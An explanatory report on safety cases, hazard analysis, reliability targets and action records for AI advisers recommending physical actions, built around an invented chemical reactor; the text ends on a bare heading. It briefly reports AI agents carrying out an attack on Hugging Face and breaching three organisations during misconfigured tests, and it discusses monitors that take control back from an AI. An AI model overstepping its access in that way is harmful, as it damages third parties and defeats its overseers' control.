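# Safety cases and independent audits for physical actions recommended by AI

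## Physical action recommendations and safety cases

AI systems now recommend changes to the physical world, such as a new feed rate for a chemical reactor, a drug dose for a patient, a climb for an aircraft, or the next step for a laboratory robot. A *physical action recommendation* is an AI output that proposes one specific change of this kind, which a person or another system then carries out or refuses. The AI component that produces it is the *adviser*. Engineers in nuclear power, offshore oil and other hazardous industries already write *safety cases*. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Writing one for an adviser is awkward because the adviser does not carry out the action itself. Whether its output does harm depends on who acts on it, how quickly they act, and what safeguards are in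 place if the advice is wrong.

### The reactor example

The following plant and its figures are invented. A vessel holds 1,000 kg of liquid at 82 °C. Reagent flows in at 4.0 kg/min and reacts, giving off heat that a cooling system removes. An AI adviser recommends raising the feed to 4.6 kg/min and predicts that the temperature will peak at 86 °C. It makes 200 recommendations a year, and an operator accepts or rejects each one. The temperature must never pass 100 °C, the *safety limit*, which follows from the chemistry and not from the adviser's calculations. A trip, an automatic device independent of the adviser, cuts the feed at 95 °C.

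Each kilogram of reagent releases 1,500 kJ. The liquid has a heat capacity of 3 kJ/(kg K), so warming the whole vessel by one degree takes 3,000 kJ, and without cooling, one kilogram of reagent raises the temperature by half a degree. Once the reagent reacts as fast as it is fed, the reaction gives off 100 kW at 4.0 kg/min and 115 kW at 4.6 kg/min. An operator who accepts the recommendation is relying on the cooling system to remove the extra 15 kW. The vessel normally holds about 6 kg of unreacted reagent, which keeps reacting after the feed is cut and can add 3 °C without cooling.

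### Four levels of autonomy

*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) provides a scale for classifying such a system. The British safety consultancy Adelard wrote the report for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). The right-hand column below applies the scale to the invented reactor.

| Level | What the AI does | At the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Provides information or insight that may support an operator's decision | Displays the temperature trend and an estimate of unreacted reagent |
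| Advice | Suggests an action, which an operator reviews and must actively accept | Recommends 4.6 kg/min; the operator makes the change |
| Limited control | Takes simple decisions within a narrow scope, such as one actuator or one parameter up to a preset limit; an operator can veto them | Sets the feed rate directly, up to a fixed maximum |
| Full autonomy | Plans complex sequences of actions across several interdependent systems, probably with limited oversight | Runs feed, cooling and discharge through a whole batch |

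A physical action recommendation belongs to the advice level when a person decides whether to act on it. If another system accepts it automatically, the level is limited control, whatever the makers call it. An example is a controller that applies any feed change below a ceiling. Adelard gives the flow rate through a pipe as an example of limited control, so only the operator's approval separates the hypothetical reactor from that level. If the operator approves everything, the reactor is in practice under limited control. The levels are illustrative, and one system may show features of several. Adelard also recommends that work on assurance methods start with the levels up to limited control before moving to full autonomy.

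The scale puts information and advice together under the heading "no action". That is accurate about the software and could mislead about the danger, as three imagined cases show:

- An adviser overestimates a reactor's cooling, and the operator who raises the feed on its word overheats the vessel.
- A dosing program suggests ten times the right dose, and a nurse gives it.
- A collision-avoidance advisory sends an aircraft up into another's path, and the pilot has seconds in which to obey or doubt it.

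In each case a person took the final action, but the error arose earlier, in the software. Adelard notes that an AI component with no direct connection to a safety function may still advise people who can affect safety. How much protection those people provide depends on whether they have the time, experience and knowledge to recognise a wrong output. Adelard adds that a company may be buying the AI to raise throughput or employ less skilled operators, both of which weaken that protection. Advice is also harder to check than information. An operator who distrusts a displayed temperature can read a second thermometer, but no instrument shows the correct feed rate.

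### Hazard, risk and "as low as reasonably practicable"

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), defines a hazard broadly as something that can cause adverse effects. Its staff guide, *ALARP "at a glance"*, gives water on a staircase as an example. For an engineered system, it is more useful to define a *hazard* narrowly, as a state of the system that can lead to harm. At the reactor, one such state is a vessel with too much unreacted reagent in it. The harm is the injury to a worker, and a bad recommendation is one possible cause of the hazard. Distinguishing the hazard from its causes matters because a blocked valve or a tired operator could cause the same state with no AI involved.

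HSE defines *risk* as the likelihood that a hazard will cause its adverse effects, together with a measure of those effects. A likelihood of "one in a thousand" means little without knowing what the effects would be and what is being counted. If it means one in a thousand recommendations, and 200 are made each year, the effects would occur once every five years on average.

British law requires risk to be *as low as reasonably practicable*, or ALARP. The test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The test deliberately favours safety, since a company must adopt a safety measure unless it can show that the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. HSE gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to prevent five staff from bruising their knees is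 grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people plainly is not.

ALARP therefore differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a second temperature sensor would cost £20,000 over its life and avert harm valued at £15,000. Ordinary analysis would not justify the sensor, but under ALARP the company may well have to fit it. HSE publishes no formula for when a cost becomes grossly disproportionate to the benefit, but it advises that a larger initial risk justifies a larger excess of cost over benefit. In most cases, its inspectors compare the plant with recognised good practice instead of calculating costs and benefits. If a new technology has no recognised good practice, they weigh the risk directly against the sacrifice needed to reduce it.

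Adelard considers it currently infeasible for an AI component to reach the reliability of conventional software, but does not rule out its use at nuclear sites. If the remaining risk is tolerable and the AI removes larger risks than it introduces, the risk could still be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Showing that a risk is tolerable does not show that it is ALARP, however. An engineer might cap an AI adviser's output so that every value it can produce is safe, but Adelard points out that a random number generator behind the same cap would be just as safe. The company still has to show why the AI is preferable to a conventional alternative. After examining possible uses of AI with industry in a trial programme, the regulator, ONR (2026), concluded that a wider range of uses than industry had first proposed can go ahead safely under the existing rules. It left specific applications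 to its normal regulatory process.

### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A *claim* is a statement that is either true or false, such as "no accepted recommendation takes the reactor past 100 °C". *Evidence* is something tangible that bears on the claim, such as test results, inspection reports or operating records. The *argument* is the explanation of why the evidence supports the claim. In large cases, engineers break the main claim into smaller ones and often draw the result as a diagram.

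*Assurance Cases* (Stroud, 2026) illustrates the idea by asking whether a car is roadworthy. Stroud, who works at Adelard, showed certificates from the MOT, Britain's compulsory annual vehicle test, the newer of which records a pass on 14 April 2026. The claim is that the car is roadworthy today, and the evidence is the certificate, which covers only the day of the test. An argument has to connect the two, perhaps that a qualified tester inspected the car against the legal minimum and that little can have changed since. The same certificate lists a nail in a front tyre and a cracked rear lamp as faults for the owner to watch and repair if necessary. The nail is a good reason to think the car's condition may have worsened since the test. Safety engineers call this a *defeater*, a specific reason to think that a claim may be false or its evidence insufficient.

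The international standard on the subject, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, which Stroud quotes, distinguishes valid arguments from sound ones. An argument is *valid* only if the truth of all its premises would make the conclusion true. It is *sound* only if it is valid and its premises are true. For example, the argument "Every car that passes the test stays roadworthy for a year; this car passed last month; so it is roadworthy" is valid but not sound, because the first premise is false. The standard calls for soundness, so a reviewer who finds no gap in the logic must still check whether the premises are true.

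### Where safety cases came from

The safety case developed in British nuclear licensing. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation* recounts how a 1957 fire in a plutonium-producing reactor at Windscale led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and a dedicated inspectorate. *Regulatory reform*, an article by the safety consultancy Risktec, traces the concept of the safety case to the later Nuclear Installations Act of 1965. According to the article, safety cases became more widely used after chemical accidents at Flixborough in England in 1974 and Seveso in Italy in 1976 prompted European rules on major hazards.

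Stroud instead dates the original concept to the inquiry into Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil and gas platform. That inquiry is a better starting point for offshore safety cases than for the concept itself. Fire and explosion destroyed the platform on 6 July 1988 and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations. *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) reports that the first was to require operators to submit a safety case for each of their installations. The regulator had to accept the document before operations began. *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* (Baily, 1996), written from inside HSE, says the changeover ended in November 1995.

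The older approach was prescriptive. According to Stroud, British workplace safety relied until the mid-1970s on many detailed rules, which legislators had added in response to events over some 200 years and which were hard to keep up to date with new technology. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 set a goal and left open how to meet it. A safety case requires the company to work out what makes its own plant safe and defend its answer, whereas under a prescriptive rule the regulator works this out and the company shows that it has complied. Allison (1995), then head of HSE's offshore division, called the change a radical shift.

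Goal-based safety cases are practical for an AI adviser because no settled checklist exists yet, and goals stay relevant longer than specific practices. Adelard notes that any definition of good practice in AI development may very quickly go out of date. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), an earlier Adelard study advising ONR, found that the regulator's safety principles were strong but that the accompanying guidance would need interpretation before anyone could apply it meaningfully to machine learning.

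Wilkinson observes in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that, in practice, many regimes mix the two kinds of rule, and that Cullen explicitly recommended both. He was responding to the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who counts the duty to write a safety case as itself a prescriptive rule. Wilkinson accepts this only in a narrow, academic sense. A more damaging objection is that companies can write safety cases as a box-ticking exercise. Sujan (2016) reports criticism that such poor practice contributed to accidents, and cites studies that found little evidence of how well safety cases work as a tool of regulatory oversight. Regulators take the criticism about box-ticking seriously. ONR's guide to safety cases for inspectors has an appendix on the shortcomings identified by the review of the loss of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft.

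### The action record and the safety case

Judging an adviser requires two documents of different scope. The first, the *action record* (a working name, not an established term), covers a single recommendation. For the step from 4.0 to 4.6 kg/min, it would state the conditions under which the recommendation holds and what the operator decided. The reactor would accumulate 200 of these records a year.

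The plant has a single safety case, which is revised as things change. It covers the whole system that makes the recommendations, which must include the operator, the trip, the cooling and the procedures as well as the software. Adelard thinks it very unlikely that anyone can build enough confidence in an AI component alone, so any justification will mainly concern the people and equipment around it.

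Neither document can replace the other. An operator could complete every line of an action record for a recommendation based on a wrong estimate of the cooling, and even a sound safety case cannot show what an operator actually did. Action records can, however, provide evidence for or against some claims in the safety case. If it includes the claim that operators reject any increase in feed while a cooling pump is down, a year of action records will show whether they did. The records will provide almost no evidence about whether the trip works at 95 °C, because in a well-run year the reactor never gets that hot. That evidence has to come from testing the trip.

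## Finding the hazards and setting the reliability needed

Before a company acts on an AI adviser's recommendations, it has to find out what could go wrong and decide how often that can be allowed to happen. Analysts define the system's boundary, list the ways a recommendation could cause harm, set limits based on those hazards, and calculate how reliable each safeguard must be.

### Where the system ends

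Adelard considers a safety case boundary around the technology alone too limited, and describes a wider one that includes operators, organisational processes and the data that shaped the model. With the wider boundary, the safety case for the invented reactor also covers the operator's screen, the sensors, the feed valve and the people who supply and update the adviser's data.

The narrow boundary hides faults that arise between parts. Suppose the adviser gives feed rates in kg/min, while the valve panel shows a percentage opening. An operator can convert one into the other wrongly even when both work as intended. An adviser with network or tool access may also act outside its channel. In 2026, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out a July attack on the software platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured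 tests.

Within the wide boundary, a recommendation can be unsafe in at least five ways:

- **Wrong.** The adviser recommends 4.6 kg/min when the cooling cannot remove 115 kW.
- **Late.** If all cooling stops at the present feed, the vessel warms by 2 °C a minute and, without the trip, reaches 100 °C in nine minutes. Advice to cut the feed in the tenth minute is correct and useless.
- **Missing.** The adviser gives no warning while reagent builds up, and the operator takes its silence as a sign that all is well.
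- **Right but misread.** The operator enters 6.4 instead of 4.6, and the reaction comes to give off 160 kW.
- **Right but carried out in the wrong state.** The operator accepts the step, deals with an alarm elsewhere, and opens the valve after a cooling pump has stopped.

Software tests can reveal wrong answers, but they can't reveal when someone misreads a correct answer or acts on it at the wrong time.

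### Deriving the limit from the hazard

At the reactor, the danger is heat that the cooling cannot remove, including heat that the reagent has yet to release. Each kilogram of unreacted reagent can add half a degree without cooling. For a vessel at *T* °C that holds *m* kg of unreacted reagent, the condition for staying within the safety limit if cooling fails and the feed stops is therefore

*T* + 0.5*m* ≤ 100.

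In normal running the left side is 82 + 3 = 85. A vessel at 80 °C with 45 kg of unreacted reagent is cooler than usual, but the left side is 80 + 22.5 = 102.5. If the cooling failed, the trip would not protect this vessel, because 15 kg would still be unreacted when the temperature reached 95 °C, enough to raise it another 7.5 °C. Cutting the feed at 95 °C is sufficient only if the vessel then holds no more than 10 kg of unreacted reagent.

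If the analysts had built the limit on the adviser's own predictions, any error in the adviser would have moved the limit too.

### HAZOP and STPA

A *hazard and operability study*, or HAZOP, is a structured meeting of people who know the plant. They take one quantity at a time, apply a fixed list of guide words to it, and ask what could cause each deviation and what would follow. For the feed rate, part of the result might look like this:

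| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| More | Feed exceeds what the cooling can handle | Adviser overestimates the cooling | Temperature climbs; the trip should cut the feed |
| Less | Feed is too low for a while | Adviser responds to a false high temperature | Vessel cools, the reaction slows, and reagent accumulates when the feed resumes |
| Other than | Reagent is more concentrated | Supplier changes the product | Each kilogram releases more than 1,500 kJ |
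| Late | Operator makes the step 20 minutes after the recommendation | Alarm elsewhere on the plant | Cooling may have changed in the meantime |

The "less" row is the most valuable because lowering the feed, which seems cautious, can lead to the cool vessel full of reagent that the trip cannot protect. That hazard needs its own safeguard, such as a device that blocks the feed when the vessel is too cold for the reagent to react properly.

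In *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), which Leveson developed, analysts name the losses and hazards, then draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each part of the system. At the reactor, the adviser informs the operator, the operator sets the valve, the valve changes what happens in the vessel, and sensors send readings to both the adviser and the operator. For each control action, the analysts ask when it would be dangerous to take it, to omit it, to take it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Raising the feed to 4.6 kg/min is dangerous if a pump is down, or if the operator does it before accumulated reagent has reacted. Keeping it there is dangerous once the conditions that justified it have ended.

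The last step in STPA is to ask why a sensible person would do any of this. For example, the panel lamp might light when someone switches the pump on, whether or not coolant flows. The operator then accepts the step, wrongly believing that coolant is flowing, and no component has failed in the ordinary sense. A HAZOP team could find the same problem, but its guide words direct attention to the feed rather than to what the operator believes. HAZOP is better at tracing a physical deviation to its consequences, so the two methods are worth using together.

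Both methods rely on knowing how each part behaves and fails, which is a weakness when one part is an AI model. Adelard warns that an opaque model undermines any claim to have found every hazard. It considers how far HAZOP applies to such systems an open research question, and proposes building a catalogue of typical AI faults with matching guide words. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes one adaptation from the University of York. It uses a modified HAZOP to find errors in the system's picture of its surroundings, including those that stem from sensors or machine learning, and a separate analysis to find decisions that would be undesirable even if that picture were perfect. Applied to the reactor, this would distinguish an adviser that misjudges the cooling from one that detects that the cooling is weak but still recommends more feed.

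A narrow output makes the hazards easier to analyse. If the adviser can only output a feed rate, it can only err by setting the rate too high or too low, and analysts can trace the effects of both errors through the plant without understanding the model. They still do not know when or how often the errors will occur.

### Three claims a company can make

For each hazard, the safety case has to explain why the adviser's mistakes are acceptable. Adelard sets out three high-level claims and expects a real system to combine them, with different claims for different hazards.

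A company may claim that *the AI's failure is tolerable* because no output can cause a hazard in the wider system. If so, nobody has to tell good outputs from bad ones. A mechanical stop on the reactor's feed valve can't support this claim. Without cooling, even the present 4.0 kg/min would overheat the vessel in minutes, so no stop that allows a useful feed rate makes every recommendation safe.

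A second possible claim is that *other components prevent the harm*. The operator may reject a bad recommendation, and the trip may cut the feed. The trip's task is simpler than the adviser's because it only compares a temperature with 95 °C. Adelard thinks it unlikely that a conventional device could work out an AI component's correct output in every case. If one could, the company would install that device instead of the AI.

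Finally, a company may claim that *the benefit outweighs the remaining risk*, the ALARP argument that the AI removes larger risks than it introduces. If the AI adviser detected cooling failures earlier than operators do, the company could weigh the accidents this prevents against those its bad recommendations cause. It could not count the extra product from a higher feed rate as a benefit.

The reactor's safety case would rely mainly on the operator and the trip, and that claim calls for numbers.

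### How reliable the trip must be

The figures in this calculation are invented, like the plant. Suppose 1 recommendation in 1,000 is dangerous, meaning that it would take the vessel past 100 °C if the operator followed it and the trip failed. With 200 recommendations a year, that makes 0.2 dangerous ones a year. Suppose also that the operator catches 9 in 10, an assumption that needs evidence of its own. The company's target is no more than one overheating in 10,000 years from this cause. If *q* is the probability that the trip fails when needed, then

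200 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 × *q* ≤ 1/10,000, so *q* ≤ 1/200.

| | Operator catches 9 in 10 | No credit for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous recommendations a year | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Demands on the trip a year | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Trip may fail on at most | 1 demand in 200 | 1 demand in 2,000 |
| Safety integrity level | 2 | 3 |

The *safety integrity level*, or SIL, comes from IEC 61508, the general international standard for automatic protection systems. IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants such as refineries and chemical works. For a device that has to act no more than once a year, level 1 means it fails on between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 demands. Each higher level is ten times stricter, up to level 4. The standard also sets requirements for design quality and redundancy, so a device with a very low failure rate can still miss a level if its design process was careless.

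The calculation covers only one cause of overheating. If cooling faults unconnected with the adviser also require the trip once in ten years, demands on it rise from 0.02 to 0.12 a year. To keep all overheating within the same target, the trip could then fail on at most 1 demand in 1,200, which requires level 3 even with a vigilant operator. A company that considers only the adviser when setting the trip's level may therefore buy one that is not reliable enough.

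Standards for AI in this setting are still being written. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) gives guidance on three uses: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, and AI that helps to design safety functions. The reactor's trip is closest to the second. A technical specification, TS 22440, is meant to set requirements. The German standards body DIN lists the same three uses in *Artificial intelligence*, its entry for the first part of the specification. The part containing worked examples was a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed its comment period on 11 April 2026.

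### What testing can show

The weakest assumption in the calculation is that only 1 recommendation in 1,000 is dangerous. To support it by testing, the company needs about 3,000 independent trials without a dangerous recommendation before it can claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no worse than 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no dangerous recommendation in *n* trials would be 0.999^*n*, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3,000. At 200 recommendations a year, 3,000 trials take 15 years. If one recommendation turns out to be dangerous, the company needs about 4,700 trials in total, which take nearly 24 years.

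Without the operator and the trip, the adviser would have to meet the target by itself, making at most one dangerous recommendation in 2 million. Testing this by the same method would take about 6 million trials, or 30,000 years of use.

Littlewood and Strigini examined this problem in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) for systems such as aircraft controls, which typically must have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. A rate of 1 in 1,000 is modest by comparison, and they accept that statistical methods can support modest claims. Their warnings about how to obtain the evidence still apply to the reactor.

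The tests must be statistically representative of real use. A reliability figure applies to a program in a particular environment, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to carry it over to another. Replaying old plant records would be much faster than waiting 15 years, but two readings taken a minute apart are almost the same trial. The records may also contain very few cooling failures, and the adviser may have learned from them. A simulator can produce cooling failures on demand, but if it contains the same mistaken model of the cooling as the adviser, the two will agree and the test will miss the mistake.

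Software also lacks the continuity that lets engineers generalise from a few tests. A beam that holds three tonnes will hold two. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software fails on specific, non-obvious combinations of events, so safe recommendations at 81 °C and 83 °C do not guarantee a safe one at 82 °C. According to Adelard, AI models have shown defects far from the boundary cases where testers normally look. In most applications a person also has to judge each test result, which makes thousands of trials expensive.

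Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns. In Littlewood and Strigini's test data from a command and control system, total running time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that often cause failures tend to be found and fixed first, leaving those that rarely do. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

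A fix can also introduce a new fault. For conventional software, an engineer can often argue that a small change affects only a small part of the program. Retraining an AI model can change its behaviour on any input, so the count of failure-free trials has to start again. If the supplier updates the reactor's adviser every year, each version gathers only 200 trials. Even a year without failures supports a claim of no better than about 1 dangerous recommendation in 67. At that rate, with the operator still catching 9 in 10, the trip would have to fail on no more than 1 demand in 3,000.

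The standards acknowledge some of this difficulty. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that one part of IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing, while another recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. More than thirty years after the original paper, Strigini (2025) was still asking, in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, how regulators should treat expensive analyses that find accidents improbable enough to permit operation but are "so often wrong".

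### Making the AI safe or using it safely

If testing cannot establish that an AI is safe enough, one response is to design the system so that its safety does not depend on the AI. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, argue that the search for safe AI is often misdirected. Restricting a model enough to assure its safety also removes much of what made it useful. They would rather leave the model unrestricted and put a simple, conventional safety function around it. In a car, for instance, AI could run the adaptive cruise control while radar and simple rules prevent collisions. A strange decision by the AI would then cause an unnecessary stop, which they class as a reliability problem rather than a safety problem.

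Their preferred design for a plant keeps the independent safety function and the old control system, and adds a monitor that watches the state of the plant and gives control back to the old system when the AI performs badly. If there is no independent safety function, the company must also prove that the monitor will hand over control before the plant becomes unsafe, that the old controls can recover the plant from there, and that neither the AI nor the monitor will interfere with those controls. Winther and Fredriksen add that whether this works depends on how fast the plant can change state.

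McDermid and colleagues partly disagree. They call for a safety case for the whole system and another for each machine-learning component, including its requirements and training data. They focus on machines such as self-driving cars, whose surroundings are complex and only partly visible. Winther and Fredriksen concede that AI may be the only realistic option for such machines.

For the reactor, using the AI safely is the better strategy, because a simple device can recognise an overheating vessel. But reliability and safety are harder to separate than Winther and Fredriksen suggest. If 1 recommendation in 100 were dangerous instead of 1 in 1,000, the vessel would overheat ten times as often with the same trip. Their monitor is meant to prevent such a rise, so the safety case has to cover how well it does so. Their analysis also leaves out human interaction with the AI, although a human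 makes every change at the reactor. Other AI advisers may have no equivalent of the trip. No device can remove a drug once a nurse has injected it, so much more depends on whether the recommended dose was right.

### When one fault defeats every safeguard

The calculation for the trip multiplied the probabilities that a recommendation is dangerous, that the operator misses it, and that the trip fails. Multiplying them is correct only if the failures are independent. In a *common-cause failure*, a single fault disables several safeguards together.

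Suppose the adviser, the operator's screen, the cooling controls and the trip all use the same temperature sensor, which has drifted and now reads 15 °C low. The screen shows 82 °C, but the vessel is at 97 °C. The adviser recommends 4.6 kg/min and predicts a peak of 86 °C. The operator sees nothing wrong and accepts. The displayed temperature then rises to 86 °C, as predicted, while the vessel reaches 101 °C. The trip does not activate because its reading is 9 °C below its setting.

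If such a drift happens once in 500 years, it adds 0.002 overheatings a year to the 0.0001 already calculated. The vessel would then overheat about once in 480 years instead of once in 10,000. A trip ten times as reliable would barely change this, since it would receive the same false reading.

Giving the trip its own sensor removes this fault, and an alarm that compares the two sensors can reveal the drift early. Other shared dependencies are harder to see. One technician may calibrate both sensors against the same faulty reference. The operator may judge the recommendation using a cooling estimate that the adviser produced, so a mistake in the estimate would affect both the recommendation and the operator's check of it.

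Adding a second AI to check the first may not help much either. Adelard warns that identical AI systems can all fail because of the same systematic fault. Training the second model on a different subset of the data may provide some diversity, but the effect is unpredictable and the company would have to test each version separately. If the training data are wrong about the cooling, or the requirements omit a case, both models can make the same mistake.

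## What the record of a recommendation contains

If an AI adviser filled in the whole action record, it would be setting the limits on its own recommendations. Each field therefore needs a named source as well as a value.

### The fields and who fills them in

This is a completed record for the invented reactor, with invented entries.

| Field | Entry for the reactor | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Raise the feed from 4.0 to 4.6 kg/min in one step | Adviser |
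| Time and expiry | Issued at 14:02; lapses at 14:12 | Plant clock; engineers set the ten minutes |
| State of the plant as measured | 82 °C on both the control sensor and the trip's own sensor; feed 4.0 kg/min; about 6 kg unreacted, calculated from other readings | Plant system |
| Versions of model and data | Adviser 3.2, trained on plant data up to March 2026 | Plant system |
| Validity range: the input conditions, taken jointly, for which there is evidence that the adviser performs as claimed | Vessel at 78–85 °C, feed of 3.5–4.8 kg/min and at most 8 kg unreacted | Engineers, from tests |
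| Boundary conditions: facts outside the adviser's control that must hold | Both cooling pumps running; coolant enters at 20 °C or below; reagent at its usual strength | Engineers choose them; plant system and laboratory check them |
| Uncertainty | Peak of 86 °C, correct to within 2 °C in 95% of comparable steps | Adviser predicts; engineers compare past predictions with results |
| Reversibility: whether, how fast and at what cost the physical effect can be undone | Valve returns to 4.0 kg/min in seconds; reagent already in the vessel stays there and can add about 3.5 °C without cooling | Engineers |
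| Stop conditions: observable events, fixed in advance, that end the action | Vessel reaches 89 °C, or either pump stops | Engineers |
| Safe state: a condition the plant can hold without the adviser and without harm | Feed shut, cooling and stirring on | Engineers |
| Decision | Accepted at 14:06; valve moved at 14:07 | Operator; valve log |
| Person | Shift operator, under a personal login | Plant system |
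| Outcome | Peak of 87 °C at 14:31; no stop condition met | Plant system |

The adviser supplies only the proposal and the predicted peak. If it also set the ceiling on the feed, a wrong assumption about the cooling could let an unsafe recommendation pass. Suppose it recommends a feed of 4.6 kg/min, which gives off 115 kW, and assumes that the cooling can remove 125 kW when the true figure is 110 kW. It would set the ceiling at 5.0 kg/min, the rate that gives off 125 kW, and its recommendation would pass. Engineers who had measured the cooling would set the ceiling at 4.4 kg/min, and the same recommendation would fail.

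The adviser can still suggest limits, since it may detect a change in the plant before anyone does. A sensible rule is to let it tighten a limit an engineer has set, but never loosen one.

No published standard appears to prescribe all thirteen fields together. Two recent designs each cover some of them.

### The authorization event

Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, proposes a record for robots, vehicles and drones under the control of AI models. His *authorization event* covers the moment when a system decides whether a proposed action may go ahead. It consists of

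(observations, proposal, estimated state, constraints, evidence, decision, fallback).

The decision can be to authorize, modify or block the action, switch to a fallback, or escalate, for instance to a person. A fuller version of the record has nine fields, adding the times of proposal, decision and physical commitment, and an audit trace of software versions and reasons.

Or illustrates the idea with a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 m/s. It travels 0.30 m before its brakes respond and 0.45 m while braking, and it needs a margin of 0.20 m, so it must have 0.95 m of clear floor. If something blocks its view and only 0.8 m is reliably clear, the system should not authorize the move. A filter for harmful instructions would allow the move, because "move to the target pallet" is a harmless request. A low-level controller might also allow it if it relied on an out-of-date map.

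Most usefully, this design separates the estimated state from the evidence that the estimate is right. If the reactor's sensor had drifted by 15 °C, a record of the temperature alone would look normal, but a second sensor's reading beside it would expose the error. When an action goes ahead on a false or poorly supported picture of the world, Or calls it a *silent failure*, because nothing crashes and no alarm sounds.

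None of the nine fields records reversibility, the person responsible or the outcome. The missing outcome is a problem for two measures Or proposes: how often a system intervenes against invalid actions, and how often it does so before physical commitment. An experimenter running a test knows which actions were invalid, but people in a working plant often find out only from what happened next.

Or presents the event as a way to compare systems, not as a standard, and he did not test it on any. He is the founder and chief executive of STATE16, a company in this field, so he may have a commercial interest in the independent authorization layer he recommends. He reviewed eleven bodies of research and found none that supplied such a layer in full, but he largely left out robotics standards and certification, so his review cannot establish what those require.

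### Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, opened the *Model Hardware Standard* (MHS) as a research preview in August 2026. According to Anthropic, MHS gives each device a standard driver, the software that translates between a computer and a piece of hardware. An AI agent can then use simple commands such as "get temperature" and "set temperature" on any of these devices. Users add facts missing from the code, such as the weight of a robot arm, in ordinary language. The driver uses these facts to produce a reference file listing what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits the driver will enforce.

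An authorization event describes one decision, whereas a reference file describes a device and applies to every command sent to it. The file could supply some of the limits in an action record, but it would not show who accepted a recommendation or what followed. Its advantage is that its limits can be enforced. According to *Holding the Light* (2026), an account of one pilot by the quantum computer maker QuEra, MHS applies the limits, interlocks and emergency stops at the hardware interface, independently of the model.

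A setting that is safe for a device can still be unsafe for the process. The reactor's feed pump might be able to deliver 10 kg/min without damage, but at that rate the reaction would eventually give off 250 kW. The safe feed rate depends on the vessel's temperature, the amount of unreacted reagent and the chemistry, none of which is a property of the pump. Users can create the file by entering the facts themselves or by letting an AI agent interview them, in which case an AI helps draft the limits on an AI. An engineer should check the file against the hazard analysis before anyone relies on it.

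The pilots covered laboratories and equipment makers:

- At Carnegie Mellon University, an agent ran a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robot arm and cameras across three computers with incompatible interfaces. Dose-response experiments went about three times faster.
- At the Janelia research campus, where MHS began, one interface replaced seven vendors' programs on a microscope rig.
- At the University of Washington, an agent watched a DNA-copying procedure and halted it at the right moment.
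- At Tetsuwan Scientific, a camera detected bubbles in a tube. noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, a technology company's summary of the pilots, reports that the system then sent a message proposing to spin the tube gently in a centrifuge, which is a physical action recommendation in the strict sense.

The Carnegie Mellon team also tested safety by inducing six faults, including a missing plate, a disconnected camera and an active emergency stop. Digital Trends' *Anthropic previews new standard to streamline AI-to-machine connections* reports that MHS blocked all six before any hardware moved. This is the right kind of test, but six faults is a very small sample. Even if they had been chosen at random, the result would show with 95% confidence only that MHS fails to block no more than 39% of faults.

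In Genentech's pilot, Claude was coordinating a protein measurement when the samples foamed, and it mistook the resulting errors for software faults. noze reports that Claude first retried in the same well with different settings, which stirred up more bubbles. *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D* (Buntz, 2026) also reports the extra foam and adds that human experts had to intervene. Claude was told to move to a clean well and mix less, and it did so for the rest of the run. All of this could have happened without breaking a device limit, but a stop condition such as "two failed attempts in the same well" would have caught it. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's spatial and physical reasoning still needs expert oversight, and that MHS does not yet work with equipment that lacks a programming interface.

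All these results come from Anthropic and its partners. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) accept company previews as evidence of a system's existence, design and disclosed failures, but warn that they typically lack independent replication, fair comparisons and a full count of attempts. Accounts of the baseline also differ. QuEra says that four specialists spent two to three weeks on its earlier laser script, while noze and Digital Trends both report months.

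Access to MHS remains narrow. *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard* (Forlini, 2026) describes a preview open to only a handful of companies. Anthropic plans to make MHS open source but declined to give dates, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Tests New Way For Claude To Work With Robots*. noze found no public specification on 29 August, so outsiders could not check what the reference file must contain or how a driver enforces it. In October, the instrument maker Waters (2026) announced that it had joined the programme. But MHS may not become the common format. Danaher, which Anthropic lists as exploring MHS, is also building an agent platform for its instruments with Microsoft, according to Asianet Newsable's *Danaher Teams Up With Microsoft To Develop AI-Powered Scientific Instruments* (2026). Laboratories also already have a common format for connecting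 instruments, SiLA 2, which dates from 2018. noze sees MHS as new because an AI model can read its device description, which includes the safety limits.

### What one approval covers

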